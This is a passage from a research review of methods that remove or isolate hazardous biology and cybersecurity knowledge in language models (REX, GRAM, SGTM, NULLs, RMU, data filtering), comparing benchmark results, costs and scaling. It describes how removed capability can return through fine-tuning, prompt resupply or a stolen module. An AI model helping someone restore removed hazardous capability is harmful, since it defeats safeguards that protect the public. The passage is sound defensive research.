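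Jin and colleagues studied in detail how ordinary post-training affects REX, the method that adds removable experts to a finished model, but they did not test deliberate relearning. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on the same 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, in the same order, with the life-science parts of the collection removed. Testing ordinary post-training matters in practice because, as they note, Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland found in 2024 that fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove.

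On Qwen3.5, REX's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of a separately tuned version of RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. Jin and colleagues measure how much of the removal survived by

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{W_{\text{original}}-W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}}-W_{\text{before}}},$$

where $W$ is the WMDP score and "before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning. For REX the share is $40.4/50.8$, or about 80%, and for RMU it is $4.9/39.1$, or about 13%. A high share isn't enough to recommend a method, because there may have been little removal to keep. NPO kept more than all of its removal on this measure, but its score only went from 76.4% to 76.0%.

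To get the 42.8%, Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back after the RMU clean-up, fine-tuned the complete model, and then deleted the experts again. During fine-tuning, the router kept sending biology-related text to those experts. According to the researchers, updates that would have strengthened the model's biology knowledge therefore went mostly into the experts and were deleted with them. The complete model from the same run, intended for approved users, scored 81.7%.

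Only someone who holds the removable experts can do this. A person who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without them. Jin and colleagues also tested this case by deleting the experts first and then fine-tuning what remained, and the score on Qwen3.5 rose to 63.0%. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores after fine-tuning and, in brackets, the share of the removal that remained.

| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
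|---|---|---|---|
| REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning | 42.8% (80%) | 55.0% (53%) | 41.3% (83%) |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 63.0% (40%) | 64.6% (35%) | 55.7% (51%) |
| RMU | 78.3% (13%) | 82.0% (3%) | 60.8% (36%) |
| Original model, fine-tuned | 84.0% | 84.5% | 78.8% |

The top row covers the developer's own post-training. It supports leaving the component attached during post-training and deleting it just before release. Developers could try the same with GRAM or SGTM. Even so, nearly half of the removal was lost on Intern-S2.

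The second row is closer to what an innocent outside user would do. REX still beats RMU on all three models, but by much less, and by only 5 points on Gemma 4. For cybersecurity, the advantage can disappear. When Jin and colleagues deleted the experts first, REX and RMU both ended at 35.7% on Gemma 4, and PDU, another method for editing finished models, did slightly better at 35.5%.

An outside user would start from a public model that had already been post-trained with the experts attached, such as the one scoring 42.8%, and train it further. Even the second row doesn't quite match that situation, and Jin and colleagues didn't test a second round of training. The score might end up below 63.0%, since the public model has already learned to follow instructions and might need less training, or the second round might bring back what the first had left hidden.

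Jin and colleagues couldn't measure a head start because they had no reference model that had never learned biology. But the rise from 32.4% to 63.0% can hardly be new learning, since the fine-tuning data contained little or no life science and the same training raised the original model's score by only 0.8 points. Some life science may have slipped through, and practice at answering questions may have helped a little, but most of the 30.6 points must come from knowledge that was still in the public model's weights. This supports the suspicion that RMU's clean-up had blocked much of the biology that REX left behind.

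Leaving out life-science data probably also makes the results look better than many innocent users would get. A hospital that adapted the public model to summarise patients' notes would train it on the kind of text that Jin and colleagues left out. Deliberate relearning would go further still, and REX's resistance to it is unknown until someone compares REX with a model trained without the hazardous texts.

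## Whether harmful knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge

Even if no amount of fine-tuning could restore the harmful knowledge, removing it might also take away useful knowledge, or might leave enough useful knowledge for the model to do the harmful task anyway. Both problems come from overlap between harmful and useful knowledge, but overlap in the weights differs from overlap in the subject matter.

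### Overlap in the weights and in the subject

Harmful and useful knowledge are entangled when they overlap in a model's weights. How much they overlap depends on how the developer trains the model. Wybitul and colleagues, for example, used gradient routing to reduce the overlap without changing the training data.

Harmful and useful knowledge can overlap in the subject itself, regardless of how a model stores it. A virologist who develops vaccines needs to know how viruses enter cells and copy themselves and how the immune system responds, and someone who wanted to misuse a virus would need to know much the same. Even if a network stored each of these facts in its own neuron, the developer would have to keep or delete each one for both people.

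Let $H$ be the knowledge that a harmful task requires and $U$ the knowledge that the model should keep. Without losing useful knowledge, a developer can remove at most $H\setminus U$, the part of $H$ that isn't needed for anything useful. Better training can bring a model closer to this limit, but no architecture can change which facts are in both sets.

A model trained without the forget data gives a rough measure of how much neighbouring subjects depend on it. In the Wikipedia test by Shilov and colleagues, leaving out the biology articles only slightly reduced performance on medicine, chemistry and environment. SGTM reduced it far more, so most of SGTM's loss on those subjects must have come from something other than their dependence on biology. The filtered model could still learn some biology from medical articles, however, so its results slightly understate that dependence.

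Virology is probably harder to separate from biology than biology is from chemistry. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues leave open whether virology and biology are so closely related that even data filtering can't separate them cleanly. When O'Brien and colleagues measured how much harmless biology their filtered models kept, they counted high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, because these overlap too much with the WMDP questions. Their finding that filtering did little harm therefore doesn't cover the subjects where harmful and useful knowledge overlap most.

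### What REX took from neighbouring subjects

Jin and colleagues studied this conflict more directly by separating ten biology and health subjects in MMLU from the remaining subjects and comparing the original models with the public versions that REX produced. In the table, "fine-tuning" means the developer's own post-training, which used no life-science data.

| Subjects and stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
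|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and health, original | 86.9% | 88.7% | 81.5% |
| Biology and health, after REX | 66.9% | 68.2% | 59.8% |
| Biology and health, after REX and fine-tuning | 72.8% | 76.8% | 66.5% |
| Other subjects, original | 81.7% | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| Other subjects, after REX | 79.0% | 83.2% | 70.3% |

The ten subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but account for 57–75% of the loss. Removing cybersecurity knowledge also lowered scores in four computer-science subjects by 15 to 23 points. Those four make up only 3% of the questions, so the overall MMLU score fell by at most 2.4 points.

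RMU alone can leave the neighbouring subjects largely intact, but it doesn't always. When Jin and colleagues applied just the RMU step to the original Intern-S2, the model kept 85.8% in biology and health, although its WMDP-Bio score was nearly as low as REX's. On Qwen3.5, RMU alone lowered the overall MMLU score by only 0.6 points, so even if the entire loss fell on these ten subjects, they would have lost about 4 points. On Gemma 4, however, a separately tuned version of RMU left 60.4% in biology and health, almost the same as REX.

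The knowledge that REX removed from neighbouring subjects may have been harmless, in which case the method should have kept it. It may instead have been the foundation of the hazardous knowledge, in which case RMU spared those subjects only because its removal was shallow. Jin and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They describe RMU alone as suppressing answers to the test, whereas deleting the experts also removes the surrounding knowledge.

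Durable removal and losses in neighbouring subjects seem to go together, at least in three models. On Intern-S2, fine-tuning undid nearly all of the removal by RMU alone, but only part of REX's. The version of RMU that removed so much knowledge of biology and health from Gemma 4 also had a more lasting effect there than on the other two models.

That doesn't make the losses necessary, and I think much of the damage was avoidable.

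Fine-tuning without life-science data recovered 30–42% of what had been lost in the biology and health subjects. The recovered knowledge was probably still in the weights, like the hazardous knowledge that returned. REX also provided little protection for ordinary biology, because Jin and colleagues used general web text as the retained data. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their classifier on expert-labelled examples of both hazardous and ordinary biology, so it could learn to distinguish them.

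Filtering the training data can also remove one field and leave a neighbouring one mostly intact, as Rathi and Radford showed with medicine and biology. To find out whether REX removed more biology than it had to, someone would have to train the same kind of model without the hazardous texts and check whether it knew any biology that REX's model lacked.

### Working out what is missing

Even if a developer removes exactly $H\setminus U$, the model might still derive it from what remains, as NULLs did with inferred facts. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains this by dividing knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which combine them. In its example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger perfectly, but "big" and "striped" have to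 stay because the model needs them to describe zebras, so it still has what it needs to reason about a big, striped cat.

This argument is conceptual, but *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337", using about 5,000 examples per place. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No example identified City 50337 as Paris, but afterwards the model could often name the city, its country and a typical food. It did worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt and made it answer without step-by-step reasoning. The fine-tuned model had therefore probably made the inference during training, where there was no written reasoning to inspect.

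A filtered model would face a harder problem than GPT-3.5, which already knew about Paris and only had to work out which label referred to it from thousands of consistent hints. Another task was closer to constructing something new. GPT-3.5 had to state a mathematical function after seeing only inputs and outputs, and it failed on some functions. But GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared the two, and both are far less capable than the models of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

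Reconstruction also requires that the missing fact follow from information that remains in the model. Enough distances determine a city's location, but general knowledge of bridges doesn't reveal the year in which the small town built its bridge. Many facts in biology likewise come from experiments whose results nobody could have predicted. If a procedure needs ten such details and a model guesses each correctly half the time, independently, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts ($0.5^{10}$). Someone who can check each detail separately needs only about 20 guesses in total. Such checks usually take much more time and money in a laboratory than in software, so removing facts should hinder a model more in biology than in hacking.

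A model can fail badly at reconstructing removed knowledge from what it still knows. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, kept most of their knowledge of biology, but the token-filtered ones answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A much larger model would presumably reason better from the same knowledge of biology.

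### Supplying what is missing

A model doesn't have to reconstruct a fact if someone puts it in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the removed material, then with a suitable prompt

$$\hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X)\approx M(\hat X).$$

This applies even to a model that never saw the material, so no improvement in unlearning can prevent it.

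O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking still resisted answering, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

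Since the answers were in the abstracts, the test mainly measures reading comprehension. It doesn't show that a filtered model could turn many papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can give the model a search tool could also search without the model, so it may offer little extra help. That argument is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less convincing when the model is an agent that can read and combine thousands of papers, which few people could do themselves.

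O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who control access to a model connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users, and give everyone else the same model without the database. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They accept that these filters have limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and someone can split a forbidden question into parts that look harmless. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a filter.

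### The sceptical argument

Reconstruction and resupply suggest a general argument against removable components:

1. A harmful capability depends on general knowledge and reasoning.
2. The model has to keep these, because useful work depends on them too.
3. Therefore, deleting a component can't remove the capability.

Most tasks that worry developers depend on knowledge and skills that also have harmless uses. Planning an experiment, for example, takes general biology, arithmetic and the ability to notice mistakes. Reciting a private address depends much less on such general abilities.

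The second premise is true of reasoning but only partly true of knowledge. A model that answers a shop's customers could lose most of its college biology and still do its job, but a model for medical students could not. A developer who can offer approved users a complete version can also leave some useful knowledge out of the public version. Some developers might therefore accept REX's losses in biology and health, even if they are collateral damage.

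Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Opening a safe takes hands, which everyone has, but it also takes the combination. The argument needs a further premise, that the model or its user can obtain whatever else the task requires. The evidence for this premise varies more by subject than the evidence for the other two. Filtered models did badly on questions about medicine and hazardous biology when they weren't given the answers, so their general knowledge wasn't enough, but Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after filtering.

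The evidence against the sceptic also concerns knowledge more than capability. WMDP tests knowledge of facts related to weapons, not the ability to carry out a project, and Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text. A model could do badly on both measures and still really help someone who supplied the missing facts.

Removal can reduce risk without making a harmful task impossible, because the user has to supply the missing knowledge. Someone with little training may not know which facts are missing or recognise a wrong answer, and someone who can do both needs the model less. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning requires suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they estimate that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert effort.

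Such costs would deter many individuals but not a well-funded group. If the weights are open, only one person may have to pay them, because anyone who restores the knowledge can publish the resulting model. When the developer runs the model, removal could also make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford expect a capable model to need a lot of written reasoning to make up for missing knowledge, which would give monitoring systems more text to check. If the model inferred the missing knowledge during training, as in the experiment with Paris, there would be no such record.

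Deleting a component can therefore achieve something, although the sceptic is right that it can't guarantee safety. Shumailov and colleagues themselves call unlearning incomplete rather than useless.

### From private records to skills

The balance depends heavily on what the developer wants to remove. The table lists targets roughly from most to least separable. The order is a judgement, since the experiments behind it used different models and methods.

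| Target | Overlap with useful knowledge | How it could return |
|---|---|---|
| A private record | Almost none | Someone supplies it |
| A book | Its plot and ideas appear in other texts | Quotations, reviews and summaries |
| A language | Shared names, related words and grammar | Missed passages or examples in a prompt |
| A scientific field | Large, especially with its parent field | Inference, papers in a prompt or fine-tuning |
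| A skill | Often nearly complete | The model's general abilities may be enough |

A private phone number is the easiest knowledge to separate because no other ability depends on it and a model could not work it out by reasoning. How separable a book is depends on what someone wants removed. The exact wording is fairly separable, but the story may also appear on many websites.

A language is a much larger target, but text in it is unusually easy to label. Shilov and colleagues removed nearly all of their model's Spanish with only a modest loss in English. However, a model can learn some of a language from small traces of it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. Removing a language also doesn't remove the facts written in it if the same facts appear in English.

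In a scientific field, specialised experimental results are easier to separate than the principles behind them. GRAM matches filtering on virology, which is encouraging, but this comparison can't show whether filtering itself keeps out enough harmful knowledge.

Harmful and useful knowledge are hardest to separate in skills such as planning, debugging and persuasion, because people use the same skill for good and bad ends. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness in their filter. It looks for tokens about medicine, but a text can teach a capability without mentioning the subject.

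O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for harmful tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which take no special knowledge. They point to studies in which models trained without toxic text sometimes resisted attacks less well after safety training than unfiltered models did.

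## What isolation costs and how far it has been scaled

Even when a subject separates well from the rest of a model's knowledge, a developer has to decide whether isolating it is worth the drawbacks. Isolation may slow training, require extra parameters, or make the model worse at everything else. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but mostly in models far smaller than the ones people use.

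### The price of each design

Shilov and colleagues express the price of SGTM in training compute. They trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted the curve

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss that an ordinary model reaches with compute $C$. After ablation, their Wikipedia model was as good at general subjects as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. (The paper gives 6% in some places, possibly because of rounding.)

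SGTM's compute penalty is larger when measured against filtering than against the ordinary model. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data trained more on other subjects in place of the biology that was removed. On general subjects, they performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% more compute under the weak filter and 15% more under the strict one. Relative to the weak filter, SGTM's general performance was therefore equivalent to using about 14% less compute ($0.95/1.10 \approx 0.86$).

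The penalty depends heavily on how the masking works. At the end of training, a model trained with the original form of gradient routing performed about as well as the weakly filtered model had a fifth of the way through. At the other extreme, a model trained with the looser version of SGTM, which lets biology articles also change the embeddings and the MLPs' outgoing weights, was about 1% better than an ordinary model on general subjects before ablation, though it kept more biology knowledge afterwards.

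Ghosal and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter NULLs model with a standard transformer of the same size on four common tests and found no measurable loss of general ability.

| Test | Guessing | NULLs | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Winogrande (what a word refers to) | 50% | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
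| SciQ (science exams) | 25% | 63.9% | 63.1% |

The averages are 56.0% and 55.5%, a difference well within the uncertainty. But neither model is very capable, and both barely beat guessing on Winogrande, so a real loss of ability could easily go unnoticed.

The main drawback of NULLs may be the computation and memory they require. Only 600 of the 8,500 neurons in each MLP of the Wikipedia model are active on any one article, but the published code computes all of them and then sets most to zero. Skipping the inactive neurons could avoid much of that computation, but the model would still have to store them. Ghosal and colleagues also had to block attention between articles that shared a training context, because otherwise one article's contents could reach another's sinks.

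In the 800-million-parameter experiment, Roland and colleagues measured an average compute ratio on general text of 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. How much training GRAM saves depends on what the developer would otherwise do. Its single training run replaced five filtered ones, and would replace sixteen for a developer who wanted every combination of the four domains. LoRA adapters on a filtered model also need only one full-length run, and their ratio was 0.95, so the saving isn't unique to GRAM.

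Adding modules doesn't seem to hurt performance much, at least up to a point. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of restricted story topics from 4 to 20, with the total amount of restricted text fixed, the score on general stories stayed at about 0.88, but removal became slightly less complete. The modules do take up space, though. The four in the 800-million-parameter experiment held 197 million parameters in total.

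### GRAM from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM at seven sizes, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. At every size, the four restricted domains together had 1% as much text as the general data. They trained one filtered model and one LoRA model on general text and virology at each size. The table gives compute ratios. The results for the two largest sizes come from single runs.

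| Parameters | General text, filtering | General text, GRAM | Removed subjects, filtering | Removed subjects, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 100 million | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 200 million | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 400 million | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 billion | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
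| 5 billion | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The study's scores on removed subjects seem to come from removing the other three subjects from a model that keeps virology, although Roland and colleagues describe them as results for virology. In their separate test of the 800-million-parameter model with only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.76 on cybersecurity and 0.65 on nuclear physics. The average is 0.49, the same as in the table, and the LoRA average matches too. Averaging such different scores also hides which subjects became easier to remove.

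The gap between the ordinary model and the ablated one grew steadily with model size. The gap between the ordinary model and one trained on filtered data grew just as much, so both mostly reflect what a model doesn't learn without the restricted texts. One likely reason for the growth is that larger ordinary models saw more of these texts, from about 2.5 million tokens per restricted domain for the smallest model to about 250 million for the largest. Model size and training data grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

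The difference between GRAM and filtering matters more for judging isolation. On the removed subjects, it shrank from 0.039 at the smallest model size to 0.001 at the largest, so there is no sign that GRAM isolates knowledge less well as models grow. SGTM's leakage rate also fell with size. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse than filtering at every size, by 0.006 to 0.031.

Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models still retain more knowledge of the removed subjects in absolute terms. With the modules for those subjects turned off, the largest GRAM model predicts text on them about as well, on average, as an ordinary model of the same size 42% of the way through training. By that point, the ordinary model has been trained on roughly 100 million tokens from each domain, forty times as many as the smallest ordinary model sees in its full training. A falling compute ratio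 therefore doesn't mean that a larger public model is less dangerous than a smaller one.

The ratio is also hard to interpret above 1, because calculating it requires extending the fitted curve past the end of the ordinary model's training. The largest GRAM model scored 1.51 on virology with the virology module on, so the curve had to be extended well past that point.

### Removable experts in larger models

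Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, about 600 times the size of the largest GRAM model. REX has come somewhat closer to that scale because it starts from finished models. Jin and colleagues used models with 26 and 35 billion parameters. The same laboratory then built REX into its own 35-billion-parameter model, described in *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

Starting from a finished model is cheap. Zheng and colleagues trained the router and the experts, both new and original, on about 40 million tokens of hazardous text and 27 million of general text. The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took

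$$6 \times (3\times10^{9}) \times (6.7\times10^{7}) \approx 1.2\times10^{18}$$

operations, about a sixtieth of what it takes to train an 800-million-parameter GRAM model from scratch. The RMU clean-up and later post-training add to this. The saving comes with weaker isolation, since the original weights have already learned the hazardous material.

The effect on general ability varies. Jin and colleagues note that their public models kept more than 91% of the original scores on MMLU and two other general tests, but this figure excludes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered the GSM8K score from 71.4% to 53.6%. Post-training raised it to 69.9%, compared with 72.2% for the original model after the same training, so most of the damage was easy to repair.

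In Safin-1.5, one set of 16 removable experts per layer covers both biology and cybersecurity. After deletion and several kinds of further training, the model scored 43.7% on WMDP-Bio, down from 82.6%, and 33.2% on WMDP-Cyber, down from 58.3%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 77.1% to 76.8%.

This makes REX appear to barely reduce performance, but the finished model had also gone through a new round of safety training. The same kind of safety training raised the MMLU-Pro score of a version without REX from 77.1% to 79.4%, and the version with REX scored about 2.6 points below that. However, the version with REX was better at following instructions (87.1% against 84.3%), and the two versions may have been trained with different recipes, so neither difference can be confidently attributed to REX alone.

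### What loss and multiple-choice scores can miss

Language-modelling loss averages over every token in a text, but a dangerous task may depend on very few of them. Take a 1,000-token procedure that contains ten unguessable tokens, such as quantities and temperatures. If removal lowers the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.01, the model can no longer supply the procedure. Yet the average loss rises by only

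$$\frac{10 \times \ln(0.9/0.01)}{1000} \approx 0.045.$$

A model could show the same rise if it had only become slightly worse at imitating the style of scientific papers, and still retain its knowledge of every quantity.

Multiple-choice tests measure factual knowledge more directly, but the model only has to recognise the right answer. If Safin-1.5 guesses whenever it doesn't know, a score of 43.7% means it knows about 25% of the answers, compared with 77% for the original model. The score doesn't show whether that quarter includes the most important facts or whether the model could carry out a project.

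Better tests are difficult to run on small models. A model with 254 million parameters can't complete a complicated biology project even with its removable component attached, so such a test can't show whether deleting the component removes that ability. Shilov and colleagues judged their models too small for even WMDP to give meaningful results. Jin and colleagues' models are large enough for practical tasks, but the evidence that REX removes hazardous knowledge from them still comes from multiple-choice questions. A more useful experiment would be to test the complete model and the public one on the same long tasks, much as Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on finding and exploiting software flaws.

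### What production use would require

With SGTM, GRAM and NULLs, the developer has to decide before the most expensive part of training what may need to be removed later. For NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer might treat each publisher or author as one source to handle copyright claims, and each document as one source to handle privacy requests. A real training set would probably need both kinds of source.

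Later removal requests may not match these choices. Suppose a person wants to remove a detail that appears in ten Wikipedia articles. Disabling all ten masks would work if each article's sinks stored a separate copy of the detail. But if the backbone learned the detail through repetition, the detail would survive, although a model retrained without the ten articles wouldn't know it. Tests that remove one article at a time can't distinguish these cases, because the detail remains available from the other nine. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

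If a new subject turns out to be dangerous, a GRAM model has no module for it, so the developer would have to retrain the model or fall back on editing the finished one.

Instruction tuning raises another difficulty because GRAM chooses modules using a label for each batch of text, and a conversation with an assistant may move from cooking to viruses and back. If the developer trains on that conversation with the virology module off, the general weights learn the answers about viruses. With the module on, some of the general skill of answering questions may end up in the module, or the general weights may come to depend on it. REX partly avoids this problem because its router chooses experts for each token. Removal also remains more effective in REX when the experts stay attached during post-training. Zheng and colleagues keep the experts attached during safety training too, but test the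 model without them because that is the version they would release.

The version given to an approved user needs its own safety tests, and four GRAM modules allow up to sixteen versions. The complete model still needs refusals, monitoring and careful vetting of its users, because someone with legitimate access to a removable component can misuse it.

The developer also has to keep the component secret. One of GRAM's 49-million-parameter modules would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the rest of the model were public, anyone who stole that file could restore the capability immediately, without any training data. A developer who filters the data and trains only one model has no such file to protect.

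These difficulties may explain why adoption has been slow. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that GRAM hasn't been used in any Claude model and that "we're not sure it ever will be". Safin-1.5, from October 2026, is the closest known step towards adoption, but it is a research model from the laboratory that invented REX. As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to serve customers with a model that isolates knowledge in this way. Filtering, by contrast, is already used in released models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.
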